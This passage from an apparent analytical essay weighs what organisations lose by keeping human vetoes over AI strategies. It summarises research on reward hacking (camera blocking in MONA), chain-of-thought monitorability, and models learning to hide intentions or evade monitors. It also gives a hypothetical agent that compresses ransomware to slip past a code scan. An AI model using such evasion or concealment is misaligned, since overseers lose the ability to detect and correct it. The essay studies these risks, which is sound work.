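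*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the third setting. The original team had computed approval exactly, from a known good strategy. Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval that a simple program had learned from examples.

| Training method | Runs with camera blocking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
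| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data the original team released, so they confirm its report but do not repeat the training. The third row comes from new, much smaller experiments, which used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with around a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. Heath thinks the learned approval did badly mainly because training was too short, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. Still, managers are more like the learned approver than the exact one. If longer experiments gave the same result, most of the performance lost by requiring understandable strategies would come from overseers failing to recognize ordinary good work, and only a small part from their failing to recognize brilliant strategies.

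### The legibility tax on checkable answers

Unlike MONA, which restricts the strategies a system learns, the training behind the legibility tax restricts how a system presents its answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* measured this tax using school mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get answers right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

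They then trained the model against a much smaller one, typically with about a thousandth of its computing power, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new version of the small model on the latest deceptive solutions. By the end, the large model was considerably more accurate than before this training, and people could judge its helpful solutions as well as they could judge its original ones. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee put the two models' accuracy at about 60 and 80 percent, so requiring understandable solutions reduced the number of correct answers by roughly a quarter.

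The gap in ability between the two models also mattered. With a checker ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions were both weak and hard to read. With a checker as large as the model it checked, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a checker below some level of ability cannot verify the work at all. For overseers, this would mean that the performance lost to keeping solutions understandable does not rise smoothly as AI systems improve, and that at some point giving up more performance would no longer make the solutions understandable.

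The researchers thought their estimate of the tax might be too high. Their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, so requiring clear text also limited how it could solve the problem. They proposed having one model solve the problem without that requirement and a second model turn the result into a clear argument.

In 2026, Kim and Lee built such a pair, a solver and a translator that rewrote its solutions for a weaker checker, using smaller, older models and similar problems. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and the translator got 56.9 percent. On these figures, the tax was close to zero. A model trained by a method like the earlier one got only 22.3 percent, though part of that gap may be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge, but they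 observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organized.

Separating the work from the explanation is probably the best reason to doubt that understandable strategies must be much worse. It takes more computation, since the organization must train and run a second model, but the plan can stay the same. The method works only if there is a convincing argument for the translator to find. A correct answer to a school mathematics problem always has a short proof, but the case for the supermarket's pricing plan may consist of thousands of weak correlations that no one can shorten without leaving out what makes the plan work. In an example from the earlier paper, people recognize a face easily but struggle to put into words how they know whose it is.

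A translator shows that an answer is right, not how the first model reached it. Managers given a sound argument that the pricing plan would raise profit still would not know whether the systems had chosen it for that reason.

### The monitorability tax on readable reasoning

A system's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many current language models produce before their answer, may provide evidence of the system's purpose. It sometimes includes an explicit intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from what the monitor can see.

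*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on this work by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores monitorability by multiplying two rates: how often the monitor catches cases that have the property, and how often it clears cases that don't. In the veto formula's notation, this is *t*·(1 − *f*). A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and the procedure in the starting example would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Across 13 kinds of test, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only an agent's actions and final answers. Scores also tended to rise when models reasoned at greater length.

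A smaller model that reasons for longer can reach similar results to a large model while writing out more of its thinking, because the large model can do more of its work in internal calculations that never appear as text. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal ability in mathematics, science and programming. A developer about to run a large model with little reasoning could usually switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer and get much better monitorability without losing ability.

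Having a smaller model reason for longer takes more computation than running the large model briefly. It also gives up some ability compared with using that extra computation for longer reasoning by the large model, though OpenAI describes this loss as small. OpenAI calls these disadvantages a *monitorability tax*. Neither comparison includes the extra time the smaller model may take to finish, which might matter more to a trading firm or an air-defence unit. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the pattern.

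Accepting the tax makes agents easier to monitor, but not necessarily easier to understand. A monitor may learn from an agent's reasoning that the agent intends to cheat without being able to tell whether an honest plan is any good. The monitor in most of these tests was also another OpenAI model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using human readers instead and treats the result as a lower bound, since other monitors may be able to use text that people cannot. The result from human readers is more relevant when people hold the veto.

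An organization cannot avoid the loss of performance just by penalizing a model for thinking about misbehavior. In an earlier study of its reasoning models, OpenAI found that strong supervision of the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. It mostly learned to write less, and some of its remaining reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". When they penalized another model only for mentioning certain topics, monitorability fell in just one of the 13 kinds of test. A firm that rewarded reassuring explanations might see its apparent loss of performance disappear while it learned less and less about its systems.

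In 2025 the outlook for readable reasoning was fairly good. Two of OpenAI's large training runs had not seriously reduced monitorability, although Guan and colleagues cautioned that two runs prove little. But on 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone cannot explain the drop.

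Sources differ on what caused the drop. According to Sify, an online technology publication, OpenAI attributes it to Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. Forkast, a news site, reports that this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent on OpenAI's measure, but also points to the model's design. It says Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model repeats internal calculations before it writes anything, so more of its work leaves no readable trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that models of this kind, which reason in internal numerical states, limit what people can see even if nothing in their training encourages concealment. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI staff were among the authors.

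If the report about Astra's design is right, a leading developer has accepted less readable reasoning in its most capable product. This doesn't show how much performance would be lost by keeping the reasoning readable, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. Measuring the loss would require comparing Astra with a version that had readable reasoning and equal resources. A system that is harder to check might still behave better. Sify reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and that it evaded monitors in tests where researchers had told it to.

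### Does the advantage lie in plans nobody can follow?

All of this may exaggerate the problem, because much of the value of AI systems comes from their speed and scale. A system that rechecks the price of every product each night, using a rule any manager would approve, saves the supermarket money. The managers could reject every plan they couldn't understand and still keep this benefit.

Scale also helps in finding strategies. Farquhar and colleagues note that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one, so a system can find plans that people could not find themselves but can still recognize as good. As an illustration, suppose the values of possible plans follow a bell curve, and a human team considers 10 plans while an AI system considers 1,000. On average, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Now suppose that managers can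 understand only one plan in ten, and that those plans are as good as the rest. The best of the remaining 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The requirement lowers the value of the best plan by 0.7 standard deviations, but the firm keeps 1.0 of the 1.7 it had gained over the human team. If the system considered 10,000 plans, the firm would keep 1.7 of a gain of 2.3.

The weak point is the assumption that understandable plans are as good as the rest. This may be roughly true in a young market with many obvious improvements left to make. Where people have competed for decades, as in Go, they have already found most of the good moves they can understand, so the remaining gains are more likely to come from moves they can't. The supermarket's nightly price checks are probably closer to the young market, while its plan to sell 400 products at a loss looks more like Go.

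Making a system easier to understand can also slow it down. OpenAI's smaller models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and MONA requires overseers to judge a plan in pieces small enough for them to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues expect that those pieces might have to be very short for far more capable systems, which could be a severe constraint. A system that gains most of its advantage by acting in seconds could lose much of it if someone must approve every piece.

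Another objection is that opaque strategies may be worse than they look. In the programming experiment, the ordinary model received high reward for poor programs. In the mathematics experiment, training only for correct answers made solutions harder for people to judge, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. This suggests that people who trusted its unreadable solutions because of its good average accuracy would have been relying on it even where it was most likely to be wrong.

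Farquhar and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could happen in business. An agent trained to earn profit discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware in fraudulent emails. A basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if the company used the scan's results to train the agent, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scan missed it. Profits would rise, the alarms would stop, and the company would record the scheme as a successful strategy until someone traced the emails.

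Faults of this kind affect both sides of the veto formula. If an organization estimates *g* from the results of opaque strategies before their faults have appeared, the estimate leaves out later losses and is too high. Suppose ten such strategies each appear to gain 1 unit, but one eventually turns out to have a net loss of 6. The average gain is then (9 × 1 − 6) / 10 = 0.3, not 1. In the starting example, the break-even loss for a drifted strategy would fall from about 26 units to about 9.

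Understandable strategies can also contain hidden faults. In the mathematics experiment, the errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler with each round, and people judged those solutions less accurately, although that part came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

### From single systems to organizations

The losses measured so far range from almost nothing to about a quarter of correct answers in the original mathematics experiment, and are higher still with weak training methods. None of them is an estimate of what a firm or a military unit would lose. The experiments tested single models on small tasks, and the researchers usually knew the right answers, which the methods often relied on. The small checker in the mathematics experiment learned from solutions already marked right or wrong. Its designers expected the approach to be less useful where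 such labels are too hard or expensive to collect, and the supermarket has none for its pricing plans.

In one respect, the experiments probably understate how much performance a veto loses. They applied the requirement during training, so the systems could search for the best strategy that met it, whereas a manager's veto comes after the search is over. In the illustration with 1,000 plans, if the system proposes only its top-ranked plan and the managers refuse it, the firm falls back on the human team's plan and loses the whole advantage of 1.7 standard deviations instead of 0.7. To lose only 0.7, the firm would have to ask for the best plan that its managers can understand, and the system would have to be able to identify which plans they can understand.

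The experiments may overstate the loss in another respect. Someone with 45 seconds to check a solution is a poor stand-in for a board that can hire economists and take a month. An organization can also let one department use a strategy it does not understand while requiring clear reasons in another, whereas each experiment applied one requirement to a whole task.

The number of systems also matters. Most of the experiments tested whether an overseer could follow one model's work. Kim and Lee's translator, for instance, started from one solver's complete solution. An organization that divides a plan among many agents, like the teams Shen and colleagues studied, may have no single complete solution to translate.

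Even if the percentage of performance lost were known reliably, its financial cost would depend on the business. A delivery company that planned routes 1 percent less efficiently might lose little money, while a trading firm that predicted prices 1 percent less accurately could lose most of its profit. The cost also depends on what people do with a recommendation they cannot understand. Some will refuse it, but others will accept it or change part of it, and the experiments on training provide little evidence about which they choose.

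## What happens when people overrule machine recommendations

People sometimes accept advice they cannot understand. At Tapestry, the New York company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, staff accepted more recommendations from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could. This counts against the argument's second claim, that overseers will refuse strategies they cannot understand. Field studies at other firms help show when overruling a machine loses or makes money.

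### The model that staff could not read

Tapestry's allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two algorithms designed to help them. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of the decisions came with a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in sixteen weeks of sales and in other information such as promotions and holidays. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

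When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often, and they did better with it. The simple average performed about as well as the model, but allocators did worse with it because they overruled it. When they did, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

The researchers then interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions, and identified two causes. In the first, which they call *overconfident troubleshooting*, people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. For example, if the average recommends sending eight handbags to a store because the store sold many last week, an allocator can decide that a coach party must have bought them, and send four. Allocators often made up stories like this to connect the algorithm's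 inputs with its output. They had little to base such a story on when the recommendation came from the machine-learning model.

The second cause is *social proofing*, the practice of involving respected colleagues in developing and testing an algorithm so that others will trust it. Tapestry's allocators knew their peers had worked on the machine-learning model, and they took this as a reason to accept its advice when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues think the effect came from the combination of peer involvement and a model nobody could question, so it is hard to say how much illegibility contributed by itself. Testing that would require offering allocators an illegible model that no colleague had helped to build.

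If the supermarket's managers behaved like these allocators, they might have found fault with a simple rule for nightly price changes but approved the plan to sell 400 products at a loss, provided that people they respected had worked on the system. Their veto would then put them at less of a competitive disadvantage than assumed in the argument, because it would block fewer good plans that they couldn't understand. It would also protect them less, because they would trust the system's plans even if it had drifted since their colleagues tested it two years ago.

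However, unlike an overseer watching for drift, the allocators had not been asked to check whether the algorithm's goals were still the same as the company's. Their job was to match stock to demand. Each decision was also small. A recommendation to send eight handbags looks ordinary even if nobody can explain the number, whereas the supermarket's plan looked strange from the start. When a recommendation surprised Tapestry's allocators, they looked for the reasoning, and being able to see some of it gave them grounds to refuse. An overseer with a rule against anything unusual can refuse without seeing any of the reasoning.

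Other research also suggests that explanations have mixed effects on trust. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment with explanations that list the features behind a prediction. People read these lists as causal accounts, filled them in with what they already believed, and became more or less confident in the prediction as a result. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* used an interactive prediction task and found that making a model interpretable did not robustly increase trust. Showing people how the model's predictions had turned out increased trust more, but this is of little use for a strategy whose results take years to arrive.

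*On Interpretability and Overreliance* compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with a black box, accounting for what people believed beforehand. It found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies. Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overwhelms them.

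Some evidence also supports the common assumption that people reject recommendations they cannot understand. At Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, managers can replace the prices an algorithm sets. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, confirmed in interviews that some managers distrust the algorithm because they cannot see how it works, and that this can lead them to intervene. The researchers measured what the interventions were worth, but not how many of them resulted from this distrust.

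### Two experiments on prices

Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, then chooses the discount, up to 70 percent, that should maximize profit. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market closely, can override it. They can only lower the price, and they always propose the same discount for every country. During the period studied, their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and accounted for about 15 percent of revenue but only 7 percent of profit.

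Three of the four researchers work for Zalando, which agreed to ignore managers' price changes for a random selection of products and keep the algorithm's prices. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of overrides they expected to do worst, based on the difference in predicted profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. The managers did not know about the experiment.

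The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. It blocked both good and bad overrides. The table shows what happened to the products that managers had wanted to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
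| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The first experiment alone suggests that managers should leave prices to the algorithm, but the figure of 237 percent exaggerates the case because profit on these products was close to zero compared with the change. When the researchers split the products by the predicted quality of the override, one group was losing money under the managers' prices and the other was making some. The second experiment also included overrides from the worse half of the ranking, and the gain from blocking them was so small that it could have been due to chance.

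The clearest result of the second experiment is that blocking the better overrides reduced profit by about a third. Across all overrides, the gains from good ones roughly offset the losses from bad ones. Zalando would gain most by keeping the good overrides and blocking the rest, and Huelden and colleagues propose using the same ranking to do this.

The ranking makes sense for a retailer that trusts its forecasts, but it would be a poor way to judge overseers who are looking for drift, because it scores human decisions by the machine's own estimate of profit. If that estimate had drifted, the ranking would tend to discard the overrides that were correcting it.

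The experiments also suggest that a rule against unusual decisions can cost money, though here the rule restricted the software and people profited by overruling it. Zalando's algorithm works within limits on how deep a discount can be and how much a price can change from one week to the next, which guard against drastic moves based on shaky forecasts. Managers can go beyond these limits, and the researchers believe that the best overrides made money partly for this reason. The researchers did not compare overrides that broke the limits with those that stayed inside them, so this remains their interpretation.

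### What people know that the machine does not

A manager who overrules an algorithm may have *private information*, meaning knowledge that isn't in the algorithm's data. At Zalando, someone who watches only men's outdoor sportswear may notice a change in taste before it appears in the sales figures. But the average product category contains about 39,000 products, too many for anyone to set a separate price for each one in each country. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries, which is appropriate if demand also varies between them.

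In a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of an automated decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has much less sales history to learn from for new parts than for old ones.

If the merchants' judgement helped only on products in their growth stage, it helped on a small part of the range. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, lists 17,476 products in a large field experiment on forecast adjustments, and 521 of them, or 3 percent, were in their growth stage. The 24 merchants had on average more than 700 products each. A merchant who spent ten minutes a year on each product would need about three working weeks, so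 it would make sense to spend most of that time on growth-stage products.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An earlier draft reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, which let the researchers compare locations that had the test with those that did not yet. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average, even though managers might be expected to have plenty of private information from meeting the applicants.

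This evidence is weaker than Zalando's because nobody assigned managers at random to overrule the test. Managers at badly run sites might both ignore the test and lose staff quickly. Length of stay is also only one sign of a good hire, since an excellent worker may leave early for a better job. Still, if managers had mostly acted on useful knowledge about applicants, their exceptions should have lengthened the average stay, and the researchers found the opposite.

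Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that people with more experience in a field are better at spotting an algorithm's inaccurate predictions but also more averse to its accurate ones. They conclude that people with a moderate amount of experience work best with an algorithm. A firm that gave its veto to its longest-serving managers would therefore be relying on the people most able to recognize a bad plan but also most inclined to refuse a good one.

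Overseers can be justified in overruling a strategy they don't understand if they have information the machine lacks. A supermarket manager who cannot follow the pricing plan may know that one of the eleven small suppliers is about to lose its warehouse lease. She can stop that supplier's contract, or send the plan back with the missing fact, without understanding why the rest of the plan should work. Refusing the plan because it looks unfamiliar adds no such information. A company could tell these two kinds of veto apart by recording the reasons for them, although managers who want to sound informed might learn to supply a fact each time.

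### When the machine is already the better judge

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, cites a study of lung scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60 percent of the time and an AI system about 80 percent. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system with these accuracies each decide whether a scan shows cancer, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they disagree on 44 of every 100 scans, and the AI is right on 32 of those and the radiologist on 12. If the radiologist always overrules the AI, accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent. If she overrules it in a random quarter of disagreements, accuracy falls to 75 percent. To improve on the AI, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, although she is right in only 27 percent of disagreements overall.

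An In-Mind article, drawing partly on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reports that when an AI system is more accurate than a person alone, the two together often do better than the person but worse than the AI. The article describes this pattern in medicine, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. It suggests that people who are legally or ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, that they underestimate how good the systems are, and that they trust human judgement more than a machine's. The desire to contribute would affect anyone with a veto. For example, a manager who approves every plan for a year may start to doubt that she is needed.

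The most relevant recent evidence on strategy comes from a forecasting tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). About twenty language models predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. Because the campaigns were still running, no model could have seen the results in its training data. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, and the researchers turned its 870 choices into a ranking. They also asked 346 people with management experience to judge three pairs each, and three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects.

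The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the GPT-5 family, apart from its smallest member, scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Gemini put 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. (The paper's introduction gives the investor's figure as roughly 60 percent.)

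Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding a human as the final filter can make decisions worse when a machine already judges much better than people. However, no human acted as a filter in their tournament. The researchers instead merged the finished rankings of Gemini and the best investor, and the combined ranking scored 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Merging gives the investor a say on every project, even those the investor has no special knowledge of, whereas an overseer with a veto can object to two projects and approve the other 28. The researchers acknowledge that people and models might do better if they worked together while forecasting.

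The difference between 0.74 and 0.67 is also small for 30 projects. Even the much larger difference between Gemini and the best investor had a 6 percent probability of arising by chance on the researchers' test. That comparison also favored Gemini, because it was the best of about twenty models, and a firm would have had to choose one before seeing the results. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human competitors, the models scored somewhat lower. Models that did well in the first round tended to do well again, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54.

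The tournament also removed the main reason to keep a human in the process, which is private information. Everyone read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. That was fair to the contestants, but managers who judge their own company's plans know the staff, the suppliers and how similar plans turned out before. Csaszar and colleagues note that their result may not carry over to decisions with richer information or to outcomes that depend on how well the firm carries out the plan, and both conditions apply to the supermarket's plan.

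There is less evidence on people working with language models than on people competing with them. Csaszar and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies. Kanis and co-workers found that using a model can change how broadly and deeply people think about a strategic problem without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. Camuffo and co-workers found that the design of the system, a guided assistant or a general chatbot, determined whether people evaluated its advice critically or handed over the decision. If that holds in companies, the same managers could be strict or careless overseers depending on the software.

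### Average profit and rare losses

Firms keep a veto partly to avoid disasters, and studies of average results can provide little evidence about those. Suppose overrides cost a firm 1 percent of its profit every year, but once in twenty years they prevent a mistake that would have cost half a year's profit. On average, they save 2.5 percent of a year's profit each year. A 15-day experiment has about a 0.2 percent chance of including the mistake, so if 500 such firms each ran one, about 499 would wrongly conclude that their managers should stop overriding the machine.

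Even ordinary losses can take longer than two weeks to appear. Zalando's managers often cut prices because a product has gone out of fashion and is overstocked. When the company blocked the cuts, it earned more on each item but sold far fewer. Some of the unsold clothes may have needed steeper discounts at the end of the season, after the experiments ended. If so, the experiments made the overrides look worse than they were.

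Zalando's price limits also stop the algorithm from changing prices drastically, so managers have fewer disasters to prevent. Overseers of an AI system without such limits would have more mistakes to catch, so their vetoes could be worth more than Zalando's results suggest. The field studies also don't count external losses, so they would miss any benefit an override brought to a supplier or a rejected applicant.

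The tournament shows how much one extreme case, here a success, can matter. The 30 projects raised between $10 and $481,926. The researchers also measured what share of the money raised by the five most successful projects went to projects in an evaluator's own top five. The largest project accounted for about 41 percent of that money, so anyone who left it out of their top five could score at most 59 percent. The crowd of managers, whose overall ranking was little better than guessing, scored 85 percent, which put it among the leading models and well ahead of the best investor, who scored 50 percent. The managers mostly erred in ordering the mediocre projects. An evaluator can be poor on average and still be right about the case that matters most, although one sample of 30 projects cannot show whether the managers would do it again.

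Human overseers would not necessarily catch a rare disaster. They would have to recognize it first, and older experiments suggest that they may accept the machine's bad advice instead. In-Mind describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a medical study in which radiologists missed cancers after a computer aid gave them incorrect results. People can therefore overrule good advice in ordinary cases and still accept bad advice in the rare case that leads to disaster.

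An organization could test its own overseers by planting a few harmful plans among the real ones and counting how many they stop, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands for its coding agent. Such a test would be harder to design for business strategy, since someone would have to write a plan that is bad, looks like the system's usual work and can do no damage if the managers approve it.

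## When the cost of a veto leads to losing against rivals

A firm that vetoes good plans earns less than it could, but that alone does not put it out of business. Many firms waste money for decades and survive. A veto makes a firm lose to its rivals only if rivals without one grow faster and don't ruin themselves first by following bad plans.

### The selection argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines how companies might give up their vetoes. At first, people check the output of their AI systems carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then set vaguer goals and give the systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose to rivals that don't. Hendrycks calls this story speculative and far from certain.

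Hendrycks's argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI systems, but firms' rules for overseeing those systems can meet them too. Supermarket chains differ in how readily their managers veto a plan, they mostly keep their rules from one year to the next, and a chain with a costly rule grows more slowly. Rules can also spread by imitation. A board that sees a rival growing can quickly copy its rule, so strict vetoes could disappear from an industry even if no firm fails.

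Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves and played better, but people found it much harder to see how they chose their moves. This suggests that people may give up legibility when the difference in performance is large. It is weaker evidence about vetoes, because nobody who ran a chess program risked bankruptcy by letting it play a move they didn't understand.

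In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole economies. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a "significant competitive disadvantage". Investors would add to the pressure by moving money to firms that can grow by copying software instead of training staff. They do not estimate how large the disadvantage would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, firms with a veto might still be at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would probably stop growing.

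*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, explains why the disadvantage of keeping human review grows as AI systems improve. It relies on Amdahl's law, which holds that as the other steps of a process get faster, the slowest step increasingly determines the total time. If a human overseer takes up half of a trading program's decision time, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions. Suppose the supermarket's systems take eight days to plan a price change and the managers take two to review it. Dropping the review makes the process 1.25 times as fast. Once better systems plan the change in one day, dropping the review makes the process three times as fast.

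Managers could try to keep pace by reviewing strategies faster, but their reviews would probably be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who helped resolve the Cuban missile crisis and believed that deciding within twenty-four hours would have been far riskier.

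Gwern's essay also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. For some years, players improved the results by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. The stakes are higher in business, where a decision can destroy the company. The essay mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software failed disastrously, and explains that profitable firms in high-speed trading cannot involve many people in their decisions. The speed that helps these firms grow can also ruin them, because when something goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone works out the cause.

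### Growth against ruin

A small model compares these two effects. Two groups of firms start at the same size. A veto costs each firm in the first group *τ* of growth a year. The firms in the second group have no veto and keep that growth, but drifted strategies ruin them at a rate of *h* a year. After *y* years, the expected size of the vetoing group, divided by that of the other group, is

exp[(*h* − *τ*) · *y*]

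The vetoing firms therefore gain expected market share only if *h* is greater than *τ*.

If *τ* is 3 percent and *h* is 5 percent, then after ten years the vetoing firms as a group are expected to be about 1.22 times the size of the firms without a veto. But about 61 percent of the firms without a veto are still in business, and each is 1.35 times the size of a vetoing firm.

Someone who compares the firms that survive to the tenth year may easily conclude, wrongly, that a veto leaves a firm about a quarter smaller and brings no benefit. All the largest firms operate without a veto, and the firms that failed are no longer there to study.

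Observers could correct the mistake by counting failures if there were enough of them. Suppose they want to know whether *h* is 5 percent, which would make the veto worthwhile, or 2 percent, which would not. They watch ten firms without a veto for five years. The chance of seeing at most one failure is about 75 percent if *h* is 2 percent, and still 32 percent if *h* is 5 percent.

One fault could also ruin every firm without a veto at once if they all used the same AI system. At the same 5 percent rate, there is then a 61 percent chance of no failures in ten years, during which the firms with a veto will merely look slow.

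Even a manager who knows both numbers may have a reason to drop the veto. If she drops it and leaves after three years, she has an 86 percent chance of handing over a firm 9 percent larger than it would have been with the veto. An investor with shares in every firm would want her to keep the veto.

A vetoing firm can also go under before events prove it right. Suppose suppliers stop offering a chain good prices once it is a quarter smaller than its largest rival. With a *τ* of 3 percent, a vetoing chain reaches that point after about nine and a half years. Each rival without a veto has a 62 percent chance of lasting that long. If there are five such rivals and they fail independently, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent, so every vetoing chain can be in trouble even while the vetoing group is ahead on average.

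The model's assumption that a veto prevents ruin altogether is optimistic. The procedure in the earlier example let through two of every ten drifted plans. If vetoing firms fail at a fifth of the rate of the others, *h* must exceed 3.75 percent instead of 3 for them to have an advantage as a group, and that advantage after ten years falls from 1.22 to about 1.11.

The comparison also depends on where a failed firm's customers go. It does not change if surviving firms of both kinds gain them in proportion to their size. But customers may prefer the next cheapest chain, which probably has no veto either. The group without vetoes then loses less from each failure, so *h* must be higher before vetoing firms gain share.

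Nobody has measured *h* for AI-run organizations, and even the sign of *τ* is uncertain in some businesses. At Zalando, the better half of the managers' overrides raised profit, so *τ* might be negative for a firm that could identify such overrides.

### Losses that fall on others

In the growth model, a drifted strategy ruins the firm that adopts it, but many bad strategies do most of their damage outside the firm. In the example of 1,000 proposals, the veto stopped 8 drifted plans and broke even if each would have lost about 26 units. Suppose each drifted plan would lose 100 units, of which 80 are external loss and the firm bears only 20.

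| | For the firm | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that the veto prevents | 160 | 800 |
| Gains given up and cost of reviews | 208 | 208 |
| Net value of the veto | −48 | +592 |

Dropping the veto is rational for the firm but harms society. The firm would want to keep the veto only if it bore more than about 26 percent of each loss.

The second column assumes that society gains as much from a good plan as the firm does. If half of the supermarket's gain came out of a rival chain's profits, society would lose only half as much when a good plan was refused, and the case for the veto would be stronger. The case would be weaker if shoppers gained more from lower prices than the chain earned.

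Competition removes firms for the harm they do to themselves. If a chain's plans bankrupted a few of its suppliers every year but never endangered the chain, its *h* would be zero, and it would keep outgrowing rivals that refused such plans. The bankruptcies could also hurt those rivals if they bought from the same suppliers.

### When checking costs more than automating

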